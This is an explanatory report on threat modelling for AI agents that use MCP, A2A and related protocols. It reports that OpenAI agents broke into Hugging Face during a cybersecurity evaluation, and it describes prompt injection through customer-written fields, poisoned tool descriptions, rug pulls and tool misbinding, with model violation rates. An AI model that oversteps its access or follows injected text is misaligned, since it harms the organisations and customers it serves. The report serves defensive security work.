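# Security threat modelling for AI agents that use several tool-integration protocols

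## Agents, tools and the protocols that connect them

Threat modelling means working out what an organisation has to protect in a computer system, who might attack it, where an attack could enter and which controls would counter it. The result is a structured account called a threat model. Engineers have long built threat models for websites and payment systems, and they now have to build them for AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, usually by calling tools, which are functions that do things such as query a database, send an email or edit a file.

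An agent needs an agreed format, called a tool-integration protocol, to find and use tools or other agents that act for it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another, often at a different company. Many systems use both, and the A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends "MCP for tools and A2A for agents". Each connection brings in text from a party the organisation may not fully trust, and that text can affect what the agent does next.

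### How a model comes to act

A language model by itself only produces text. The host is the application that runs the model, turns its text into action, holds its context and connects it to servers and other agents. The context is all the text the model reads before choosing its next action. A server is a program that offers tools or data to the host.

Suppose an employee of an insurer asks an assistant whether a business customer's registered address is still correct. The insurer keeps its customer records behind an MCP server. An outside verification firm runs an agent that checks company details, and the insurer reaches that agent through A2A.

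The host first requests a list of tools from the MCP server. *Tools* (2026), the part of Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification that covers tool calls, describes what the server returns. Each tool in the list has a name, usually a plain-language description, and a schema, which formally states the inputs the tool accepts. One tool might fetch a customer record when given a customer number. The host puts the list into the context beside the employee's request. The model does not receive the code behind the tools, so it has to choose by name, description and schema.

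The model then produces a short structured output that names the tool and fills in the customer number. Before anything reaches the database, the host reads this output and decides whether to allow the call. If it does, it sends the call to the server. MCP lets the model pick tools without a person prompting each call. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

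The server looks up the record and returns it, typically as text, which the host adds to the context. A server can also request more information, such as a username, and the host then repeats the call with that information attached. Once the record is in the context, the model reads the whole context again and chooses the next step. This loop runs until the model writes an answer instead of a call.

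The next step is delegation, in which one agent passes a task, and some authority to do it, to another. The host has already fetched the verification firm's agent card, a file at a fixed path on the firm's website that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The host sends the agent a message with the customer's name and address. The agent opens a task with its own identifier, reports its progress and returns an artifact, A2A's term for the finished product. It may pause during the task to ask for more information or authorisation.

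A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, as Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers. The caller sees the agent's card, the task identifier and the task's states, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The verification firm's agent may well call several MCP servers of its own to do the check, but the insurer sees only the resulting artifact. The host adds this artifact to the context as more text, and the assistant uses it to tell the employee that the address is out of date.

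### What each protocol connects

The security literature covers several other ways of making these connections. The table places each of them in, or next to, the customer-record task.

| Protocol | Possible place in the task | What identity rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain function calling | The insurer's own code fetches the record | Credentials the application already holds |
| MCP | The assistant reads the record from a server | Access tokens for the caller; the server names itself |
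| A2A | The assistant sends the check to the firm's agent | Ordinary web logins; an optional signature on the agent card |
| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | The assistant verifies a firm it has never dealt with | An identifier tied to a web domain and a cryptographic key |
| Agora | The two agents settle a fixed format for repeated checks | A fingerprint of the shared document, not of the agent |
| Agent Communication Protocol | The same job as A2A, which has absorbed it | Access tokens; optional certificates and signatures |
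| Agent Client Protocol | A developer's editor runs an agent that edits the assistant's code | The user's choice of which agent to install |

Plain function calling involves no shared protocol. A developer writes the tool descriptions into each request to the model, and the developer's own code runs whatever call the model returns. Identity is rarely in question, because one team usually controls both ends. The drawback is the labour of building each integration separately. Ten applications and a hundred tools could need a thousand integrations, according to *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, an adoption tracker and handbook.

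Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 to remove that work, and in December 2025 donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. The host runs one client, a small connecting component, for each server. Under the design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation history and enforces the boundaries between servers, and a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. A server can require the caller to present an access token under OAuth, a common web standard for granting limited access without sharing a password. The caller has less information for identifying the server. Each server declares its own name, and the specification warns clients not to tell servers apart by name, since two servers may use the same one. Tool names are also unique only within one server.

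Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. The first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026. The protocol keeps the caller's identity out of the message, as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains, and relies on standard web methods such as OAuth, API keys and encrypted connections. The agent card specifies which of these the caller should use. The verification firm can also sign its card cryptographically, so that the insurer can detect any alteration. In the second part of the developers' guide, Ghumare (2026) points out that the signature protects only the card's integrity, so the insurer still has to decide whether it wants to give work to the organisation behind the key.

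ANP is meant for agents that belong to different organisations and may not have dealt with each other before. The project began in 2024, according to its slides, which are hosted by the web standards body W3C (2026). ANP uses decentralised identifiers, a W3C standard that lets holders prove control of an identifier with a cryptographic key, without an account with a central provider. ANP's identifiers contain a web domain, and a W3C Community Group defends this choice by arguing that it fits how companies already run their sites. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes two layers above this identity layer, one in which agents negotiate a message format and another for discovering agents and carrying out tasks. A valid identifier would let the insurer confirm which domain it is dealing with, but not whether the firm at that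 domain does honest work.

Agora aims instead to make frequent exchanges cheap. Samuele Marro and colleagues introduced it in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024). Two agents start in ordinary language. If the same kind of request recurs, they agree on a written protocol document that fixes its format, and ordinary code can then handle routine cases without calling the model. In a demonstration with 100 agents, this cost a fifth as much as using natural language alone. According to the survey *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), the agents refer to each document by a hash, a fingerprint computed from its content. The hash lets both sides check that they hold the same text, but it does not establish who wrote it or whether the format is safe. Anbiaee and colleagues note that the design assumes cooperative agents and has no explicit threat model.

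Two unrelated protocols share the abbreviation ACP. IBM Research launched one of them, the Agent Communication Protocol, in March 2025 to carry messages between agents on its BeeAI platform. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) describes its login methods as bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, or optionally certificates on both sides. Parts of a message can also be signed. The protocol has since merged into A2A, as Blair and Segal (2025) announced for IBM and Google on 29 August 2025 in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*. They said that active development would wind down. The code repository, i-am-bee's *Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)*, had become read-only two days earlier. Louck and colleagues still treated the protocol as current that November, so their findings matter mainly to organisations that have not yet moved to A2A.

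The Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to coding agents, so that any agent can work in any editor. Nuri's *Agent Client Protocol (ACP)* (2025) recounts that Zed, which makes a code editor, introduced the protocol in August 2025 and that JetBrains joined soon afterwards. The editor usually starts the agent as a program on the developer's own machine, so the main check on the agent's identity is the decision to install it. A shared registry opened in January 2026, and heise online's *Integrate AI Agents into the Editor* reported that it listed only curated agents that support authentication. The agent can read and write files, but *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), a security analysis of five agent protocols, found that the specification set no limits on which files an agent may write to.

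The protocol names in *AgentRFC* need some care. Zheng and Zhang distinguish between the two protocols abbreviated ACP, but they describe the Agent Communication Protocol as still evolving and expand ANP as "Agent Negotiation Protocol".

### Which protocols are in wide use

MCP is by far the most widely used of these. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), in its update of 15 November 2026, counted about 656 million downloads of the Python and TypeScript development kits in 30 days. The official registry listed 64,935 servers, up from close to 2,000 a year earlier. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, and a listed server may have no users at all. Traffic is better evidence of use. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users made 98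 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January, though the foundation did not give the number of calls.

The headline figure for A2A is weaker evidence of use. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported in April that more than 150 organisations supported the standard, up from just over 50 a year before, but an organisation can support a standard without running it. A2A does have real deployments. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built it into their cloud platforms, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes how Huawei uses it between the assistant on its phones and the agents inside individual apps.

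The Agent Client Protocol is well established in one field, software development. Zheng and Zhang list JetBrains' editors, Zed, Claude Code and Codex CLI among its users. ANP and Agora are at an earlier stage, and Zheng and Zhang rate ANP's specification the least mature of the five they examined.

Each of these counts covers only one protocol, so they don't show how many organisations run several together. Existing products suggest that the combination is common. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore service hosts both MCP and A2A servers, and Ghumare assumes that a developer's A2A agent will call MCP servers. Even within MCP, users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, according to the project's March post on tool annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The project concludes that the risk is a property of the session rather than of any single server.

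### Why returned text is different from returned data

When an ordinary billing program reads a customer record, it copies the address into one variable and the notes into another. The contents of the notes don't change what the program does next unless a programmer has made a mistake. The best-known mistake of this kind allows SQL injection, in which a user's input runs as a database command. The standard remedy is to send the command and the input to the database separately, so that the input is never run as a command.

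A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. The employee's request, the tool descriptions and the customer's notes all reach it as one sequence of text, and it has to infer from wording and position which parts are requests and which are material to work on. Hosts can label text that came from a tool, and developers train models to give such text less authority. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in that text, but cannot guarantee that it won't. Zheng and Zhang say this differs from SQL injection because the "parser" is a language model, whose behaviour is probabilistic. A record that is harmless in one run may therefore cause harm in the next.

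In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them. Checking the format of a tool's response does little to stop the attack. An MCP server can publish a schema for its results, which the host can use to confirm that the notes field contains text, but not to check whether that text describes the customer or gives the assistant an order.

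Two more terms describe where such text can enter. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that do not fully trust each other. The insurer has an obvious one between its host and the verification firm, and a less obvious one inside its own database, because customers wrote some of what the records contain. The attack surface is the set of all points at which an attacker can supply input or gain access. For this task, it includes the tool list, the record's free-text fields, the agent card, the progress messages from the firm's agent, and the artifact. A customer who fills in a form field that ends up in the record can supply text to the model without breaking into the insurer's network.

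## How organisations build a threat model for such an agent

A form field is only one place where hostile text could reach the insurer's assistant. To find the others, a security team first lists the assets and connections, draws how data moves between them and marks the trust boundaries. It then names the possible sources of harm, lists and rates the threats, and gives each threat a control and an owner. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from an open project that publishes software security advice, reduces the work to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, how the team will respond, and whether the result is good enough.

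Elshout's (2026) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Privacy Threats in MCP and A2A*, carries out most of these steps for a system that uses both protocols. In this system, the agents of a bank and a card network work together to detect card fraud. The system is hypothetical, so the thesis cannot show how often anything goes wrong, but its inventory is detailed enough to follow from start to finish.

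### Drawing the system

When a card payment looks suspicious, the bank's fraud detection agent uses MCP to query three of the bank's own databases, which hold the customer's past transactions, identity records, and card and device details. It also uses MCP to check the customer's name with an outside sanctions service. The agent then sends a summary of the customer's behaviour through A2A to an agent at the card network, which compares it with its own records and returns a risk score. If the result is unclear, the bank's agent passes the case through A2A to an internal review agent, and a human analyst decides.

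Elshout drew this as a data flow diagram, a chart of the components with an arrow for every movement of data. It contains three agents, five data stores and four external entities, which are people or organisations outside the automated system that interact with it. The external entities are the cardholder, the merchant's bank, the human analyst and the sanctions service, which is also shown as a data store because the agent queries its database. Of the eighteen data flows, ten use MCP, four use A2A and four use neither, and the inventory lists the personal data that each one carries. Two trust boundaries enclose the bank's systems and the card network's systems.

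Listing queries and replies separately shows that they carry different data, which a single line marked "MCP" would hide. A query to the identity database contains little more than a reference, while the reply contains the customer's name, address and date of birth. Elshout warns that a team looking only at what an agent sends will underestimate the risk.

A threat model cannot cover components that are missing from its diagram. Elshout left out the banking app and payment terminal through which the cardholder's data first arrives, because neither uses MCP or A2A. One of the experts who later reviewed the work named prompt injection through the customer-facing interface as a realistic attack. Another pointed to the language model, which often runs in a cloud service that the bank cannot inspect. The diagram does not show the interface or the language model as separate components. OWASP's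 list of components for a single agent does include each local or remote model, along with the application, the services the agent calls, and supporting stores such as long-term memory.

Where to draw trust boundaries depends on the purpose of the threat model. Elshout drew them around organisations because a company loses control over personal data when it passes that data to another company. These boundaries are too coarse for prompt injection, because notes written by the insurer's customers would fall inside the insurer's own boundary. A team concerned about injected instructions has to mark who wrote each piece of text as well as who runs the server that stores it.

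### Naming the sources of harm

Anbiaee and colleagues sort threat sources into people who attack deliberately, legitimate agents that an attacker has taken over, and accidents such as configuration errors or mismatched software versions. They kept these groups abstract to rate the protocols regardless of the attacker's skill.

A company modelling its own system can be more specific, and it helps to record what each source can read or change. At the insurer, a customer can write in the notes field but cannot change the tool list. The operator of an MCP server can change tool descriptions, and the verification firm controls the artifact it returns. An employee with access to logs may not need to attack anything. At Elshout's bank, such an employee could work out which records the agent had looked up about a customer, and in what order.

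A threat model also has to count the agent itself as a possible source of harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, as the evaluator METR described that August. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the main risks, already covered rogue agents when it was published in December 2025, according to the security company NeuralTrust.

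### Listing the threats

Once the team has the diagram and the sources, it checks each flow for what could go wrong. Most teams use a checklist, and the best known is Microsoft's STRIDE. Its six categories fit the insurer's request to the verification firm quite well. Spoofing would be an impostor publishing an agent card in the firm's name, and tampering would be someone altering the result. Repudiation would be the firm denying that it had received the request. Information disclosure would be the host sending customer notes that the firm did not need, and denial of service would be someone flooding the firm's agent with tasks. Elevation of privilege would be text in the result leading the assistant to use permissions that the employee does not have.

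Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, accepts STRIDE as a starting point but argues that it misses attacks on machine learning, such as poisoned training data, and does not explicitly consider how several agents affect one another. Huang was introducing a competing framework, which is a reason to treat the criticism with some caution. Anbiaee and colleagues organised their list of agent threats to align with STRIDE, and prompt injection can be classed as tampering or elevation of privilege. The categories are broad enough to include such threats, but they don't prompt a team to consider that an agent may treat a tool's reply as a command.

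STRIDE also describes threats from the point of view of the organisation that runs the system, whereas LINDDUN, a privacy framework from the Belgian university KU Leuven, focuses on the people whose data the system processes. LINDDUN's categories are linkability, identifiability, non-repudiation, detectability, disclosure of information, unawareness and non-compliance.

The same feature can therefore be a protection under STRIDE and a threat under LINDDUN. For example, both sides of an A2A exchange can log the task's identifier. Security teams welcome this record because it prevents either side from denying the exchange, but Elshout lists it as a privacy threat because the cardholder cannot have it corrected or deleted. Three of the experts raised a similar conflict over the identifier that links an agent's MCP calls, since banks need it for the audit trails that payment and anti-money-laundering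 rules require. An organisation that applies both frameworks has to settle such conflicts itself, for instance by keeping the record but limiting who can read it and for how long.

LINDDUN also revealed how data passing through both protocols could identify a person without any attacker or software fault. The bank keeps transactions, identities and device details in separate databases, partly to limit the damage from a breach. The fraud detection agent uses MCP to combine all three into one profile, then sends a summary through A2A that contains no name or account number. But the card network holds transaction records from many banks and may be able to match the pattern in the summary to a person. The bank cannot tell from the summary alone whether it identifies anyone, because that depends on what the recipient already knows.

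LINDDUN leaves out most ordinary security threats. Huang points to denial of service, data poisoning and model theft, and recommends pairing LINDDUN with another framework.

Huang's own proposal, MAESTRO, appeared on the Cloud Security Alliance's website in February 2025. It divides an agent system into seven layers: the model, data operations, agent frameworks, infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. The team looks for threats within each layer and in how the layers affect one another. This covers problems that are easy to miss with the older checklists, such as a compromised monitoring tool that hides an attack or a manipulated registry that steers users towards hostile agents.

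Huang and Habler (2025), in *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*, applied the method to A2A in the month of the protocol's release. One of the threats they rated high was a hostile server whose agent card imitates a trusted company. They recommended checking a signature on the card, which the current version of A2A supports. However, they labelled risks "high", "medium" or "elevated" without defining a scale, so another team could not reproduce their ratings.

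MAESTRO also groups components by function rather than by owner. The insurer's host and the verification firm's agent both belong largely to the agent-framework layer, so the list of layers does not show the boundary between the two companies. A team using MAESTRO still needs the data flow diagram. OWASP describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE but did not follow it in its own guide, partly because a formal method can put off newcomers. OWASP advises each organisation to choose a method that suits its circumstances.

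The team can use published catalogues to check its list for gaps. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a page in a governance framework for the finance industry, lists several of the OWASP categories, including hijacked goals, poisoned memory, supply-chain weaknesses and insecure communication between agents. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the project's longer list of threats to systems with several agents. In February 2026, OWASP added a practical guide to developing secure MCP servers.

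MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of how attackers target AI systems. According to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), MITRE created it because traditional security models do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. The security company Zenity helped to add 14 techniques and sub-techniques specific to agents. One is context poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the text an agent's model reads to influence its answers or actions. The catalogue changes often, and Vectra AI's *AI agent security* lists the current release as v2026.07, published on 7 August 2026. For each technique in the catalogue, a team can identify which arrow in its own diagram the attack would follow.

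### Rating the threats

A team cannot deal with every threat at once, so it rates them. Elshout sorted similar flows into nine groups and examined each under six LINDDUN categories, leaving out legal non-compliance because it needs a legal analysis. This produced 54 entries, one for each pairing of group and category, so the total reflects the size of the grid more than the number of separate problems. Elshout scored each entry's likelihood and impact as low, medium or high, then used a table to combine the two scores into one rating. Eighteen entries were rated critical and nineteen high.

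More than two-thirds of the entries were in the top two levels, so the scores alone were not enough to set priorities. Elshout chose eight threats for full description using other criteria, such as how directly a threat followed from the design of MCP or A2A. So many scores were high partly because a threat counts as highly likely if it follows from the protocol's design, whatever the developer does. This definition measures how often the condition is present, which may be far more often than it causes harm.

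The definitions also affect one of the thesis's main conclusions, that crossing an organisational boundary raises severity more than the choice of protocol does. The scoring rules give a high impact to any threat that crosses such a boundary, so the scores are not independent evidence for this conclusion. The conclusion is still plausible, because a bank cannot enforce its own rules at another company.

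Anbiaee and colleagues, from the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard, rated security rather than privacy, following SP 800-30, a risk assessment guide from the US standards agency NIST. Their February 2026 assessment identifies twelve weaknesses, four at each of three stages in a component's life, and rates each one for MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP.

| Stage | Weaknesses | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
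| Creation and configuration | Weak identity checks; registration files open to alteration; clashing names; no baseline security policy | MCP and Agora most exposed, A2A in the middle, ANP low to medium |
| Operation | No firm link between a tool and its provider; weak control over shared data; excessive privileges; no rate limits | MCP and Agora high, A2A moderate, ANP mixed |
| Update and maintenance | Old credentials that still work; no protection against a return to old versions; unverified updates; uncontrolled changes in dependencies | MCP and Agora high, ANP relatively lower, with A2A's damage mostly local |

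The team scores likelihood (L) and impact (I) as 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high, and multiplies them to get the risk (R):

R = L × I

A product of 1 or 2 is a low risk, 3 or 4 is medium, and 6 or 9 is high. Elshout's table sorts the combinations the same way, except that it puts 9 in a separate critical level.

A2A's weak control over shared data applies when the insurer sends a customer's details to the verification firm. A2A structures the message but does not make the sender leave out unnecessary details. The team's criteria treat such partial protection as medium likelihood, so L = 2. Only what the sender includes in the message can leak, which fits the team's description of a medium impact, so I = 2. The product is 4, a medium risk, which agrees with the team's description of A2A as a moderate risk throughout the operation stage.

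The insurer's own rating could easily differ. If its host sends the full customer record by default and nobody monitors what leaves, the likelihood rises to 3 and the risk to 6, which is high. If a filter lets only the name and address through, the likelihood falls to 1 and the risk to 2, which is low. Because changing the likelihood by one step changes the risk category here, an organisation can start from a published rating for a protocol but has to redo it for its own deployment.

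Multiplying likelihood by impact can also give the same score to threats that need different responses. Suppose the verification firm's agent often returns addresses in an odd format, which staff correct in seconds. This likely, minor harm scores 3 × 1 = 3. A very unlikely breach that exposed every customer record would also score 1 × 3 = 3. Anbiaee and colleagues use the product only to look up a category in their table, not as a measurement, but the table still puts both threats in the same category. The insurer can avoid the problem by keeping likelihood and impact in separate columns, and by having a senior manager approve the handling of every high-impact threat, however unlikely.

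The evidence behind the ratings is limited too. The protocols were new and had few public deployments, so the team used no incident data. They based the ratings on specifications and design documents, looking in particular at whether each security control was mandatory, optional or absent. They also tested one of the twelve weaknesses, the missing link between a tool and its provider, by experiment.

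Some of the assessment's reasons do not match the current specifications. It treats A2A's agent cards as unsigned, although the later version 1.0 allows signing. Signing is optional, as Elshout points out, so the weakness remains wherever a company does not sign its card or the caller does not check the signature. The assessment also bases MCP's rating partly on the claim that agents share their whole context with tools, which MCP's architecture is meant to prevent. A server can still receive unnecessary data if the model includes it in a call, but that depends on how the organisation has built its host.

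### Assigning controls and owners

Each threat the organisation decides to reduce needs a control, and each control needs a person or team responsible for it. One of Elshout's experts distinguished governing by contract from governing by architecture. A contract can oblige the verification firm to delete the customer's address after the check, but the insurer may never find out whether the firm did so. A filter in the insurer's host that removes everything except the name and address works without the firm's cooperation.

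Elshout separates controls into three levels: the protocol's design, the architecture an organisation builds on it, and the quality of the code. A fix at one level does not repair a weakness at another. For the insurer, these levels also suggest who should own each control. The team that runs the host can own the filter, the developers can own the tests that show it works, and the legal department can own the firm's deletion duty. A2A sets no limit on how long the receiving agent keeps a task's data, and no team at the insurer can change the specification, so a named person has to accept the remaining risk or decide not to send the data.

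Ownership is harder to settle when several companies share a workflow. Two of the experts thought the bank bears the main responsibility because the customer's relationship is with the bank. Two others thought contracts between companies were inadequate across jurisdictions and preferred a neutral intermediary supervised by a government or the EU. Elshout's model includes no such intermediary, so a company building an agent today would have to rely on its own controls and contracts.

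Large companies mostly want to extend the lists of controls they already use. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises what companies and institutes told NIST when it asked for information on securing agents. The most common position, which Amazon and Microsoft shared, was that NIST should add agent-specific profiles to its existing frameworks, including SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Companies that already follow those frameworks have an interest in keeping them, but the approach also has a practical advantage for the insurer, because its rules on access, suppliers and incident handling already have owners.

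### Checking the result

Elshout tested the threat model in May 2026 by interviewing seven practitioners for about an hour each. They gave a verdict on each of the eight selected threats. A verdict of "refined" means that the practitioner accepted the threat but attached conditions or would change its priority.

| Threat | Where it arises | Priority | Confirmed | Refined | Challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
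| One identifier links all the agent's queries about a customer | MCP inside the bank | High | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| The agent combines separate records into one profile | MCP inside the bank | Critical | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Name and date of birth go to the sanctions service | MCP between organisations | Critical | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Both sides keep a lasting record of the exchange | A2A between organisations | Critical | 0 | 7 | 0 |
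| The card network identifies the customer from a nameless profile | A2A between organisations | Critical | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| The review agent receives more data than it needs | A2A inside the bank | High | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| The customer does not know about the processing | Every flow | Critical | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| The customer cannot see or contest the processing | Every flow | Critical | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The thesis's summary overstates the experts' agreement by saying that they recognised all eight threats as realistic. Five of the seven experts challenged the last two threats, mainly because they thought customers accept automated fraud checks when they agree to the bank's terms. Their objections were more about law and priorities than about whether customers know of the checks. The disagreement still matters for the method because Elshout had given both threats the highest rating.

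The panel was also narrow. Most of the experts came through Avanade, the technology consultancy where Elshout was an intern. Of the seven, only two were fully familiar with MCP and A2A, and three were not familiar with them at all. Their support for the combined profile is credible because it rests on how banks separate data and requires little knowledge of the protocols. They were less qualified to judge whether MCP or A2A causes a threat.

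The interviews also provide some evidence of current practice, about which little is public. One participant builds agents inside a large Dutch bank, which already issues single-use identifiers on the customer-facing side so that outsiders cannot link queries. Staff with server access could still link them through the MCP session. According to this participant, the main obstacles to deployment are that a single test run cannot validate a language model and that approval from several departments takes much longer than the technical work. Another expert reported serious gaps in AI governance at almost every organisation she had worked with, especially where responsibility fell between two roles.

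Even a careful threat model can go out of date within weeks. One of the main findings of Elshout's thesis, defended on 22 June 2026, was that MCP's sessions attach a single identifier to all of an agent's calls. The Agentic AI Foundation reported later that year that MCP had since become stateless, a remedy Elshout had suggested. The finding still applies to organisations that run earlier versions, and a host's own logs may link the calls in any version. The insurer would need to note the specification version beside each threat and review the entry whenever it upgrades.

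## Whether a tool is what its name and description say

Before the insurer's assistant reads a customer record, it reads a list of tools and perhaps an agent card. It relies on these to choose what to call, but other parties may have written them. The security team therefore needs to establish each tool's identity, meaning which provider runs it and which version of its description, inputs and code the insurer approved.

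Misbinding occurs when a call meant for one provider's tool goes to another provider's tool. If the insurer connects a second server that also offers a customer lookup, the customer number may go to that server instead. Tool poisoning is misleading or hostile text in a tool's name or description, which the model reads before it calls anything. The description of a calendar tool could change how the assistant handles customer records even if nobody ever uses the calendar. A provider can also change a tool's description or code after the insurer has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. The insurer's review then no longer matches the tool in use.

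A control against one of these failures may not prevent another. Verifying the provider's identity won't help if that provider wrote the hostile description, and careful reading of the description won't show that the call is going to the wrong company.

### What a name or an agent card proves

A tool's provider picks its name. Model Context Protocol's *Specify format for tool names* proposed rules for the length and characters of names, but any provider can still use a name that follows those rules. Descriptions and input schemas are no better evidence of what a tool is, because an operator who can see another server's tool list can copy them.

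Servers can also attach annotations, such as a hint that a tool only reads data. The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but the host still has to decide which servers to trust.

An agent card has a similar weakness. When the insurer fetches the verification firm's card over an encrypted web connection, the connection confirms the domain, but the company name on the card is whatever the site's operator entered. An employee who mistyped the firm's domain could therefore receive a valid card from a stranger. Anbiaee and colleagues note that A2A does not enforce unique agent identities across deployments.

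Overlapping tools can cause trouble even when every provider is honest. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* considers adding GitHub's MCP server to Magentic-One, a team of agents that can already reach GitHub through a browser and a command line. Changing the branch in the browser does not change it on the command line, so the agents could have different views of the same project.

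### When two providers offer the same tool

In February 2026, Anbiaee and colleagues tested misbinding with a payment task. A bank's assistant had to authorise a merchant payment using a tool on an approved payment company's MCP server. An attacker's server offered a tool with the same name and returned a plausible approval. The attacker had not broken into the bank's systems or the approved company's server. They gave the version tested as MCP 1.25.0, which is probably the version number of a development kit, since MCP's specifications are identified by date.

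A program chose between the two tools by a fixed rule, without using a language model. The team measured the violation rate, here the share of trials in which the payment request went to the attacker.

| Selection rule | What the team varied | Calls to the wrong provider |
|---|---|---|
| First match in a fixed configuration | Approved provider listed first | 0 of 100 |
| First match in a fixed configuration | Attacker listed first | 100 of 100 |
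| First match in a registry folder | File names put the approved provider first | 0 of 100 |
| First match in a registry folder | File names put the attacker first | 100 of 100 |
| Best match between task and description | Approved provider's description carries trust cues | 0 of 100 |
| Best match between task and description | Attacker's description carries trust cues | 100 of 100 |
| Best match, with ties broken at random | Attacker copies the approved entry | 52 of 100 |

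These figures follow almost entirely from the rules. A fixed rule gives the same result every time, so a hundred repetitions add little to the first. With two identical entries and a random choice, the expected number of wrong calls is 50, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5, so 52 is close to what chance predicts. The experiment shows that nothing in the tested software stopped the call from going to the wrong provider, but not how often a model would make the same mistake.

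In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) later replaced the script with five language models. The legitimate tool fetched a dataset and stored it in a trusted location, and a rival server offered one other tool. The rival tool's name was either identical to the legitimate tool's or unrelated to it. Its description was unrelated, copied, or reworded to claim official approval for the same function. Its inputs either fitted the request or did not.

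These choices produce 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions. The team wrote ten versions of the user's request, five of which stressed the trusted destination or intended provider. They ran each version five times, giving 50 trials for each model in each condition and 3,000 in all.

The table shows six of the twelve conditions. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of trials in which the model called the rival tool, and the second is the percentage in which it asked for clarification or declined to choose. In the remaining trials, it called the legitimate tool.

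| Rival tool | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name only | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 20 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Same name, fitting inputs | 0 / 22 | 28 / 0 | 60 / 22 | 12 / 0 | 40 / 0 |
| Same name, copied description | 0 / 22 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 46 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Same name, copied description, fitting inputs | 6 / 94 | 100 / 0 | 84 / 16 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
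| Same name, claims of approval, fitting inputs | 26 / 74 | 100 / 0 | 70 / 30 | 96 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Unrelated name, claims of approval, fitting inputs | 0 / 22 | 50 / 0 | 42 / 56 | 4 / 0 | 20 / 0 |

A shared name rarely caused a violation by itself, and the rival tool's inputs had a much larger effect. When the rival already had the same name and a copied description, giving it inputs that fit the request raised the average violation rate across the five models from zero to 78%. One likely reason is that a tool with no field for the dataset obviously doesn't fit the request.

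Banning duplicate names would not have solved the problem, because most of the models sometimes chose a rival with an unrelated name that claimed official approval. The team repeated this condition with five different unrelated names, and GPT-5.4's average violation rate was about 25%, compared with 4% in the main test. GPT-5.4 never chose the rival under one of the names, so a test that uses a single name can give a misleadingly low figure.

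Raising the number of rival tools to ten increased Qwen3.7 Max's violation rate from 40% to 100% but reduced DeepSeek V3's from 28% to zero. These rivals shared the name and had fitting inputs but unrelated descriptions.

Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked the user which tool to use when the two entries looked alike. This prevents a silent mistake, but the user may see two identical entries. The question is useful only if the host shows which server each tool came from.

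When the entries were nearly identical, three models chose the rival tool every time, whereas a random choice would have picked it about half the time. This is hard to explain from the descriptions alone. The order in which the host listed the tools decided the outcome in the February experiment and may have done so here, but the follow-up reports no test of it.

The follow-up gives better evidence than the February script about which features influence a model, but it covers only one task and one host. It cites MCP's June 2025 specification, and the two tools could appear under the same displayed name. Its rates therefore do not describe a host that puts a server identifier before each tool's name, as the current specification suggests.

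### How often poisoned descriptions work

The rival tools in those experiments only had to look suitable. A poisoned description is written to steer the model directly, often by presenting a harmful action as a routine step in another task.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the main early measurement of tool poisoning. It used 353 real tools from 45 public MCP servers and added a poisoned tool to each test. Some poisoned descriptions contained instructions to take an unrelated action, while others contained instructions to change the details of a legitimate call, such as an email's recipient. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, but its counts by attack type add up to 1,497.

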